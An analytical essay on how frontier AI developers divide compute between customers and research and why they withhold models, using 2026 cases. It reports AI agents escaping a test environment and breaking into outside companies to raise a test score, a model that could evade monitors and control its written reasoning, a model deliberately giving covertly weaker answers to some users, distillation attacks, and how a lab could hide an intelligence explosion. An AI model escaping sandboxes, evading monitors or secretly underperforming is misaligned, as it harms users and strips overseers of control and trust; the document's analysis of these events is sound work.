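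The $6 is an average, though, and the rule depends on the return from the last chip. Anthropic still puts most of its compute into research, so either more chips for customers would earn far less than $6 per dollar, or the company places a high value on faster research, and probably both. Some of the research goes into products that customers will buy next year, so not all of it is aimed at superintelligence.

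OpenAI is relying on customers to pay for most of its compute through 2030. Shilov (2026), in *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, reports that the company expects to spend $856 billion on compute over that period. If it burns $278 billion, customers have to pay for at least the other $578 billion, about two-thirds of the compute bill.

This argument for serving customers can fail in two ways. First, chips can become more expensive. If rents rise by 30%, revenue that would have paid for two chips pays for only about 1.5. Second, the chips can arrive too late. Forlini reports that Anthropic has signed up for $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. A company that expects superintelligence in 2027 would give those chips a w close to zero.

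### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes a fictional company that automates AI research during 2027. Dean's forecast supplements the scenario and includes a guess at how the leading company would use its compute. Here "early 2027" means the first quarter of the year and "late 2027" means the last.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
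| Average stock, in H100-equivalents | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| AI agents doing research | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

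Customers' share of compute falls by more than half, but the compute that serves them grows from about 75,000 H100-equivalents to 2 million because the total stock grows sixtyfold. Most of the change comes in 2027. In the last quarter, when the company is racing a rival, the amount serving customers also falls slightly, from about 2.2 million (18% of 12 million) to just under 2 million (13% of 15 million).

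Dean calls these shares "a best guess not an informed forecast". They also depend on the scenario's very fast progress. Customers' share falls partly because Dean assumes that the company will delay releasing its best models in 2027 to use them for its own research, so the table can't be evidence that companies will do this.

### How developers have actually split their compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. Serving customers therefore took about 26% of the combined amount, somewhat less than Dean's 33%. The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last few months of the year.

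The share of OpenAI's compute going to customers rose in 2025, contrary to Dean's forecast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds a roughly even split between R&D and inference, whereas Dean had expected customers to get 30%. Dean's forecast of OpenAI's total compute was much closer. Epoch AI estimates that the company had about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later, which fits an average of around a million.

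Even an equal split may understate customers' share of this compute. Microsoft also ran OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI probably leaves out the chips it used to do so. Including those chips could increase OpenAI's stock by up to 25%, which would raise customers' share to as much as 60% of the new total.

Anthropic has leaned more towards research. Epoch AI estimates that it spent $4.1 billion on training its models and about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so customers got about 40%. In the first half of 2026 its compute bill was $8.9 billion, and less than a third of that went to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). A third would be about $3 billion in six months, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. So Anthropic seems to have cut customers' share while giving them more compute, as in the example with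 four million chips. But the two estimates come from different kinds of documents, so part of the drop in customers' share could be due to a difference in accounting.

Public figures for OpenAI in 2026 cover its total compute spending but not the split between customers and research. The company planned to spend about $50 billion on compute, roughly three times as much as in 2025. In late 2025, running its models cost about two-thirds of its revenue. At that rate, its third-quarter revenue of $10 billion would imply nearly $7 billion of compute for customers, or about half of an average quarter's planned spending. If running costs had fallen to 40% of revenue, customers would be getting about a third. Either way, there is little sign yet that OpenAI is taking compute away from customers on the scale Dean imagined for late 2027.

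The forecast for experiments is harder to check because people distinguish training from research in different ways. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Dean's 4% for experiments in 2024 therefore looks low, and some of the forecast increase to 35% may reflect a starting estimate that was too small.

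### How much AI each researcher uses

OpenAI's staff have started using far more AI in their own work. According to Fortune (2026), the median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on running AI agents by mid-August 2026, up from $14 in late March. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October. This figure uses list prices, which are higher than what the chips cost OpenAI, so it may not be strictly comparable with the August one.

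This is a lot of money per person, but it is probably still a small part of OpenAI's compute. As a guess, suppose the company has 2,000 researchers who each use the median amount, $2,400 a day, for 250 days a year. That comes to $1.2 billion, or 2.4% of a $50 billion compute budget. The average is probably well above the median, because researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000 a day in August. If the average is three times the median, the share is about 7%. Dean's forecast of 4% for 2026 may turn out to be about right.

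Dean expects this share to stop at 6% even when AI does nearly all the research. More AI researchers would have more ideas, but there wouldn't be enough chips to test them, so it makes more sense to give the extra compute to experiments.

### Renting more chips

A company that could rent any number of chips at a fixed price could serve more customers without taking chips away from research. For each use, it would keep renting chips as long as each additional one earned more than its rent.

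There is a lot of compute to rent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Anthropic later agreed to rent a whole data centre, Colossus 1, from its competitor xAI. This added about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

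But the price of compute isn't fixed. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second site, more than twice what it spent on compute in 2025. The price of an hour of chip time rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause. Anthropic's main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also build AI, and Forlini notes Anthropic's warning to investors that these companies might put their own needs first.

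OpenAI ran short of compute in September 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because demand for its new model, Astra, had strained its systems (Osmonbekov, 2026, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*). Later that month, Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, took the company's new prices as another sign of the shortage. OpenAI could presumably have moved chips from research to serve new subscribers. Perhaps it valued the research more or couldn't move the chips quickly enough.

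On the other hand, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that, according to chip-market brokers, some AI startups are quietly trying to rent out spare servers. Spare servers at a few startups would be unsuitable for a large training run, but they could be good enough for answering customers' questions, which would free better chips for research.

The objection is weak over a few months, when a company mostly has to work with the chips it has, and stronger over a year or two. It may weaken again after that. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow their stock a third faster each year than the world as a whole. Within five years they would have about 80%, leaving little for them to rent.

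### Serving customers with cheaper models

A company could also keep its largest model for research and sell a smaller one, perhaps made by distillation. If the smaller model needs a tenth of the compute for each answer, the company can serve the same customers with a tenth of the chips.

Demand probably won't stay the same, though, because when answers get cheaper, people ask for more of them. If each answer takes a tenth of the compute it used to, the company needs half as many chips when customers ask for five times as many answers, and twice as many chips when they ask for twenty times as many. An agent that works all day for one subscriber can easily use more compute than a chatbot that answers a few questions, even if it uses much less per word.

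The smaller model may also sell for less, especially if a rival offers its best one. The company then saves chips this year but has less money for chips next year. In the two-period example, revenue per chip is what matters. A small model that is nearly as good as the large one could raise revenue per chip a lot, so the company would lose little by holding back its best model. It would lose much more if customers could easily tell the difference.

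### How much compute experiments can use

Research may run out of good uses for chips. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and each has time to test enough ideas to use 100 chips, or 100,000 chips in total. If the company gives them 300,000, the other 200,000 will go to larger tests of the same ideas, go to ideas that nobody thought were worth testing before, or sit idle. Denain and Wu point out that experiments already use chips less efficiently than final training runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs.

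AI agents change this by doing some of the researchers' work. If each researcher can test five times as many ideas, the same 1,000 people can use 500,000 chips. This is why Dean expects experiments to take so much of the compute in 2027, when AI does most of the research in the scenario. As research agents improve, each experiment takes less human time, so extra chips become more valuable.

How much compute a company should move from customers to research depends on whether the extra ideas are any good. AI agents could fill a data centre with thousands of weak experiments without improving the next model much. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and more chips can't always shorten the wait. A company facing these limits would do better to use its spare chips to serve customers, even if it expected superintelligence within a year.

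## Keeping models from rivals

A developer with more chips than its researchers could use might still lose ground by selling its best model, because some of its customers are other AI developers.

### How a released model helps competitors

Competitors can use a released model for their own research. Engineers at xAI wrote code with Anthropic's Claude until January 2026, when Anthropic blocked their access. According to Storyboard18's *Anthropic blocks xAI from using Claude, deepening rivalry in the AI race*, xAI cofounder Tony Wu told staff "we will take a hit on productivity" but said the loss would force xAI to develop its own coding tools. A rival that loses such a tool probably slows down until it finds or builds a replacement.

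Competitors can also distil the model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers (and on the reasoning behind them, if they can get it). In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax collected over 13 million of them. When Anthropic launched a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

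In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of making distillation the core of their AI strategy. They wrote that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on data from Claude Fable 5, which went on sale only that June. Their account isn't reliable in every detail. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't launch GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out.

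It is also unclear how much the copying helped, and Kimi K3 might have been nearly as good without Claude. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies' advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation matters to Chinese AI as a whole.

Competitors learn from a model's release that such a model is possible, even if they never use it. They can then invest in an approach they had doubted, and the model's price and speed give them hints about its size. But a developer reveals much of this as soon as it publishes test results, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview. To keep rivals from learning what is possible, it would also have to keep the model secret, and then it couldn't use the model to impress investors.

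### Hiding the first of two inventions

Economists have studied a similar problem in patent law. Suppose a company has made a small invention that is a step towards a much larger one. If it patents the small invention, it has to publish how the invention works, and a rival may use that information to reach the larger one first. The company may therefore choose not to patent the small invention, even if the law allows it. *Novelty and Disclosure in Patent Law* (Scotchmer and Green, 1990) analyses how patent rules affect this kind of disclosure, and through it the pace of innovation. If the law grants patents only for large advances, companies can't patent the small steps and are more likely to keep them secret.

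In a hypothetical case, the small invention would earn $10 million and the large one $200 million. The company has a 60% chance of reaching the large one first if it hides the small one, and a 50% chance if it discloses the small one in a patent. Hiding is worth $120 million on average (60% of $200 million) and patenting is worth $110 million (50% of $200 million, plus $10 million), so the company should hide the small invention. If the small invention would earn $30 million instead, patenting is worth $130 million and becomes the better choice. An AI developer makes the same comparison when it weighs income from a release against a lower chance of being first to superintelligence.

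Secrecy is more attractive when the law protects inventors poorly. Anton and Yao (2004), in *Little patents and big secrets*, found that when legal protection is limited and disclosure makes imitation easier, inventors protect their largest inventions mainly by keeping them secret. This fits AI fairly well, because a developer's main protection against distillation is a contract, which a distiller using a false name can ignore.

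The comparison with patents fails in two other ways. A patent tells rivals how the invention works, but people who pay to use an AI model get neither its weights nor the method of training it. However, a rival with access to a good enough model can have it do the next piece of research, which the rival would have to do itself after reading a patent.

Hiding is also safer for an AI developer than for an inventor. Someone else may patent an inventor's secret discovery and stop the inventor from using it, whereas a developer can go on using its secret model even if a rival releases a similar one.

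The biggest difference is that anyone can read a patent, but an AI developer can choose its customers. If it could sell to everyone except its rivals, it would keep nearly all the revenue without helping them catch up.

### Refusing service to rivals

Anthropic has tried several times to keep its models from rivals. In August 2025 it revoked OpenAI's access to Claude's programming interface after finding that OpenAI engineers were using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, before the launch of GPT-5, which still went ahead that month. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products or train competing models. OpenAI replied that it had been testing Claude for benchmarking and safety, that this was standard in the industry, and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's interface. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) includes both companies' statements. According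 to The American Bazaar, Anthropic agreed to keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

Anthropic again invoked its ban on competing uses when it cut off xAI, whose engineers had been using Claude through the coding program Cursor (VentureBeat, *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses*). Within months Anthropic was renting a data centre from xAI, so the two companies were still willing to do business when it suited them both.

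With Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic restricted a type of work instead of particular companies. When the model detected a request related to frontier AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models, it deliberately gave a weaker answer without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's original explanation, which cited "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development".

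AI researchers were furious. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy supported the claim that AI safety is hype to justify monopoly. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), revised two days after the launch, states that flagged requests in its apps go to an older Opus model and that the user is notified.

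Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists distributed training systems and the design of AI chips among the tasks that Fable 5 and 5.1 still block. Anthropic charges for some of these blocked requests to discourage coordinated attempts to get around the safeguards. But it sells help with other AI research. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises the company's newest public model for running machine-learning experiments and improving their results.

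The block probably hasn't slowed Anthropic's main rivals much. OpenAI and Google have strong models of their own, and anyone can send a blocked request to Opus. Anthropic also concluded in the system card that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its own research pace, even though its staff had extensively used Mythos 5, the version without the safeguards. If full access to the model didn't double Anthropic's pace, losing its help with a few tasks is unlikely to slow a rival much. A small developer without a good model of its own could lose more.

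Commentators disagree about Anthropic's motive. The company says it worries that other developers will build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. A review titled *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that Anthropic may have both competitive and safety reasons, and defends both as legitimate. *Open platforms beat power plays*, a deeplearning.ai article, describes the policy as a display of power that uses safety arguments against potential competitors. A company with either motive would want the block, so the block doesn't show which motive Anthropic has. A company worried only about the overall pace of AI would presumably limit its own use of the model too, unless it trusted itself much more than its rivals.

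### Defences against distillation

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods, including restricting access to Claude's reasoning, had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports the same range, as a 10- to 100-fold drop in stolen reasoning text.

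A 90% cut in data may reduce the benefit to distillers by much less than 90%. If the first million answers teach a model most of what it can learn from Claude, the next nine million add little. Anthropic also can't easily count data that reaches distillers indirectly. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes buying conversations from third parties as a route that is hard to close. If real customers held those conversations for their own purposes, their accounts would look normal.

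The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to watch for unusual patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Secretly altering answers is close to what Anthropic had just apologised for, and a developer that wrongly suspected an honest customer would give them bad work without warning. The agencies also warn that distillers check the quality of answers to detect countermeasures, and switch to another route when blocked. These measures can make distillation slower and more expensive, but they probably can't stop it while the model is on sale.

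### Selling products instead of the model

A developer can keep the model to itself and still make money by selling what the model makes, such as software, designs or drugs. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that the best choice depends on how far ahead the developer is.

One or two developers with a long lead can sell access to their models at a large markup because customers have no comparable alternative. If several developers are tied, customers can switch between them, so competition pushes prices down and most of the profit goes to whoever has the best products or the most compute. A developer that withheld its model in a tie would mostly send its customers to the others.

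A developer with a narrow lead may profit most by holding its model back. Suppose it is four months ahead and its new model can build a much better accounting program than any other model can. If the developer sells access, existing software companies will build that program. If it keeps the model to itself, it can build the program and sign up customers before anyone catches up. A programmer who pays for a model's answers can switch to a better model in an afternoon, but businesses that have moved their accounts to the new program may stay for years, so the short lead in AI could become a longer lead in accounting software.

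This reasoning is about ordinary profit, so it could persuade a developer that doesn't expect superintelligence soon. For one that does, product sales would probably replace only part of the revenue lost by withholding the model. No AI company has the staff to enter every industry that now uses its models, and many of its customers know their own business far better than it does. Big Technology expects that withholding the best models would probably destroy much of the income from selling access, which would be a problem for companies trying to go public. It also reports that Altman rejected the idea, saying of the technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

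Some products also help rivals nearly as much as the model itself would. A competitor can ask a general coding agent for almost any program, whereas a finished drug gives it no way to query the model. According to the US agencies, MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software development and even tried to trick the agent into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

### Hiding an intelligence explosion

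An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass people in nearly every field. A company that expected one might want to hide both its model and the fact that the explosion had begun. If rivals knew, they might spend more and take more risks to catch up. Foreign spies would have a stronger reason to steal the model. The company's own government might take over the project, or stop it if voters panicked.

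AI workers could make such a project easier to hide than past large secret projects. A few trusted researchers could direct thousands of AI agents, and the company could read everything the agents wrote and then erase their memories. Most of the human staff could work on other things without knowing how fast the secret research was going.

The company would still have to prevent leaks by the people who knew. Mills reported the staff debate over unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI before either company had superintelligence to hide. A leak might not change much, though, because people have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI that an employee who announced an intelligence explosion could sound like they were promoting a product. To convince anyone, the employee would probably need internal documents or records of the AI's work.

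Data centres can't be hidden from satellites, but satellite images don't show whether the chips inside serve customers or run research agents. The company could also have built the data centres long before the explosion started. An analyst might notice that a company had far more chips than it needed to serve its customers, but this wouldn't be much of a signal at Anthropic, where most compute already goes to other uses.

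Money is harder to arrange in secret. A company could keep selling its older models or spend money it had already raised, and Anthropic has enough cash to last for a while. But Anthropic now has public shareholders and must publish regular accounts. Staying silent about an intelligence explosion could break securities law if it made the company's other statements misleading. A private company like Safe Superintelligence has fewer people to inform but much less money.

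Complete secrecy would therefore be hard to maintain for years. But a company might need secrecy for only a few months, and it wouldn't have to hide everything. Outsiders can already check little about how fast Anthropic's research is going, and a company could hide the start of an intelligence explosion by admitting that its research was going well without saying how well.

### When a short lead matters

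At the end of 2026, five to seven developers are near the frontier, according to Big Technology. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that on 3 December the best model with downloadable weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale, whose developers don't release the weights. The lag varies by field, and in October Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity.

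Moonshot's three-month lag may depend partly on what American companies release. If Moonshot learns from the models they sell, it would fall further behind once they all stopped selling them. One company can't get the same effect alone. If Anthropic withheld its best model while OpenAI kept selling one a month behind it, Moonshot could distil OpenAI's model. Anthropic would then gain at most about a month on Moonshot, and it would lose its customers to OpenAI.

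How much a developer gains by keeping a model from its nearest rival depends on how much the model speeds up research. Suppose the developer is L months ahead. The rival does research at speed s₀ with the models it already has, where 1 is the speed with no AI help, and the new model would raise its speed to s₁. Without the new model, the rival needs L months to build one as good. With it, the rival needs only

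L × s₀ / s₁

The table uses a three-month lead and a rival speed of 1.5. The last column gives how much further ahead the developer ends up if it holds the model, measured in months of research without AI help and calculated as L × (s₁ − s₀).

| Research speed with the new model | Lead if held | Lead if released | Extra research from holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 3 months | 2.6 months | 0.6 months |
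| 3 | 3 months | 1.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 10 | 3 months | 2 weeks | 25.5 months |

The top row is closest to present conditions. METR's tentative figures imply that AI help was multiplying Anthropic's pace by about 1.7 in the autumn of 2026. At that speed, withholding a model to slow down rivals is close to pointless, because holding it for the whole three months gains the developer less than three weeks of research and gives up three months of the new model's sales.

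In the bottom row, the same three-month lead is worth about two years of research, and a developer that sells the model gives up that advantage. Even a two-week lead is worth about four months of research, more than a one-year lead is worth in the top row. A developer that expects its next model to speed up research this much has a strong reason to withhold it, but withholding it will help only for a short time.

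These numbers probably overstate the gain from holding a model back. A tenfold increase in research speed would need a lot of compute for experiments, which a rival might not have. The rival may also have a nearly equal model of its own, in which case s₀ is close to s₁ and access to the new model hardly helps. A rule that forced developers to share their internal models with one another would have the same effect. But the formula leaves out distillation, which would shrink the lead further after a release.

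A developer also can't be sure that it is ahead, because it can compare its best model only with the ones its rivals sell. If Anthropic and OpenAI each believed it had a three-month lead, both might withhold their models, and neither would gain an advantage over the other.

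## Danger and government restrictions as reasons to hold a model back

When developers held models back in 2026, they or the US government usually said the model was too dangerous. Developers rarely gave competition as the reason. The inequality represents this danger as H, the expected harm from release, which tends to grow as models become more capable.

### How capability raises the expected harm

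A rough formula for the harm from misuse is

H = N × m × s × D

where N is the number of people who can use the model, m is the share of them who would try to cause serious harm, s is the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards and succeeds, and D is the average damage from a success.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 million people can use a model and one in a million, or 100 people, would try a serious cyberattack. If each has a 0.1% chance of success and a successful attack costs $1 billion, the expected harm H is $100 million. A better model that raises the chance to 5% raises H to $5 billion, more than twice the gross profit OpenAI earned while GPT-5 was its leading model. A developer that counted this harm in full would hold the better model back even if it sold as well as GPT-5 did.

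A limited release lowers N, and better safeguards lower s. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The share of requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of almost five. If Astra makes an attack more than five times as likely to succeed, better refusals alone won't stop H from rising. OpenAI also runs other filters, so its full protection should be stronger than the model's refusals.

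H also falls once attackers can get a similar model elsewhere, and D falls as defenders repair their software. The first developer to reach a dangerous capability therefore has the most reason to wait a few months.

A model can also do harm without a malicious user if its developer loses control of it. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Fortune (2026), one of the models involved had never been on sale, and OpenAI has since deactivated it. Releasing a model adds to this risk because more copies run in places the developer can't watch.

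A developer may be liable for some of this harm and have to compensate the people its model hurts. But a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a $1 trillion company caused $10 trillion of damage, it would bear at most a tenth of the cost. Liability therefore gives a developer good reason to prevent moderate harms but too little reason to prevent catastrophes. Victims may also struggle to prove which model an attacker used.

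### Delaying release and slowing development

A company that delays a release can keep using the finished model and training its successor. If it instead slows development by training or testing less, its own staff also wait longer for better models.

Suppose a company's models improve by two points a month on some index. If it releases a model two months late and keeps training, the gap between its internal and public models grows by four points. If it pauses training for two months and releases the model on time, the gap is four points smaller than it would have been.

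Misuse by customers is mainly a reason to delay release. Loss of control is also a reason to slow development, because it can happen before any customer has the model. Slowing development is stronger evidence than delaying release that a company is worried about danger, because delaying a release can help the company reach superintelligence first, while pausing its own research makes that less likely.

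The possible reasons for a delay predict different things about how it goes and when it ends.

| Main reason | During the delay | The delay ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | The company tightens its own use of the model, or sells a version with safeguards | The safeguards pass their tests |
| Scarce compute | Prices are high and customers face usage limits | Chips arrive or running costs fall |
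| Government action | The company is ready to sell but lacks permission | Officials agree |
| Competitive advantage | Staff use the model heavily and rivals can't | A rival releases something similar |

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos Preview only to chosen partners, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that more than 40 organisations got access to check their own code and open-source software. Eleven of them, including Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, joined an initiative called Project Glasswing. Anthropic offered its testers up to $100 million in free usage.

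The aim was to give defenders a head start. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to release similar models within 6 to 18 months. In early June Anthropic expanded the programme to around 200 organisations, according to 9to5Mac (2026). On 9 June it released Fable 5, with safeguards, to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. The public got most of a Mythos-class model's abilities about two months after the April announcement and about three and a half months after Anthropic began using Mythos internally.

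The version without the safeguards is still restricted. Security teams and life scientists can apply to use Mythos 5.2, the newest version, but Anthropic vets them first.

Scarce compute may have been one reason Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April. Partners paid $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Anthropic's Opus 4.7, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Claw Times, that the White House opposed wider access, partly because extra demand could interfere with the government's own use.

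But limited compute can't explain the remaining restriction. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, so an answer from either should need about the same number of chips. Yet Anthropic sells Fable to anyone and Mythos only to organisations it has vetted. Danger explains this difference much better. Anthropic's plans for its chips would show whether it could have served the public at any reasonable price at the time of the April decision.

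Publicity is a better explanation than keeping the model from rivals, since Google and Microsoft build AI themselves and were among the first to get access. *Release tension* (2026) calls exclusivity "a powerful marketing tool" and describes an Asian bank whose board asked its chief executive how to join Glasswing. Anthropic surely benefited from the attention, but it could have done so whether or not it sincerely feared the model. Graham also told Axios that the company had never formally planned to put this version on general sale, so it may not have given up a launch.

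Safeguards also reduce sales, because they block honest customers. After complaints, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This change raises sales either way, but it raises H only if the new safeguards are looser rather than simply more accurate.

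### US restrictions on Claude Fable and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which customers were foreign, so it disabled both models for all of them. Its older models stayed on sale.

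The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the concern was about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, according to VPNCentral's *U.S. Export Control Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Claude Fable 5*. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, relays reports that Amazon had told the administration about a method of accessing Mythos 5, and that the White House feared China would get the model. These accounts may describe the same problem, since a user who gets around Fable's safeguards has something close to Mythos. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls. It began restoring access the next day.

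While Anthropic's models were off the market, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. On 26 June OpenAI gave access to around 20 companies that the government had approved. It planned a broad release within weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The restriction seems to have been short, since by September OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 Sol as an ordinary production model.

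Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. But OpenAI had just watched the government shut down its competitor's best models, and might not have felt free to refuse. It also objected publicly, saying it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default" (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*).

Government action best explains both delays. Anthropic was already selling Fable 5 and brought it back as soon as it could. OpenAI had an unusually strong commercial reason to launch widely in late June, when Anthropic's customers couldn't use Fable. A shortage of compute could still have reduced what OpenAI lost by limiting its launch. Its launch plans from before the request would show whether it had enough chips to serve everyone.

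Danger was the government's reason for acting, but it's hard to judge how serious the danger was without the evidence behind the order, including how easily an ordinary user could have bypassed the safeguards and what they could have done afterwards. Unless officials publish that evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the order was a well-founded emergency measure or an overreaction.

The order on Fable and Mythos may also have slowed research at Anthropic, because it covered foreign staff. A government that wanted to restrict only sales would need a narrower order.

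### OpenAI's pause on Astra

OpenAI slowed development as well as release. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused some reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards for success. The two-week pause affected its latest models intended for release, including Astra.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", a level in its safety rules for models that can break into many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August and restarted on 28 August, after the company tightened the rules for the systems where it trains models.

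On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. A small group of testers got the most advanced cybersecurity abilities first, with a wider programme for defenders to follow, and everyone else got a version with more safeguards.

Danger explains this case best, because OpenAI held up its own research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. If OpenAI had wanted to keep Astra for itself, it would have had little reason to stop using it. A compute shortage doesn't explain the case well either, since OpenAI launched Astra even though demand soon exceeded what the company's chips could serve.

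OpenAI may have had other motives too. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. The company was also preparing to list its shares and wanted regulators to see it as careful. These motives still depend on other people believing the danger was real.

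The length of the delay is unclear. OpenAI released the model 27 days after it first reported the possible Critical rating, but it might have needed some of that time anyway. The launch date it had planned before the July incident would settle this. Records of how OpenAI used the idled chips during the pause would show how much research it gave up.

OpenAI accepted some risk in releasing Astra. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into off-limits systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its own written reasoning and could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI judged that Astra's better behaviour and extra safeguards were enough to justify releasing it.

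Anthropic took a different course that August. According to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff were heavily using an unreleased model called Model 2 for coding, agent work and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to sell it and saw no need for a broad slowdown. The company said it routinely trains experimental models it doesn't intend to release.

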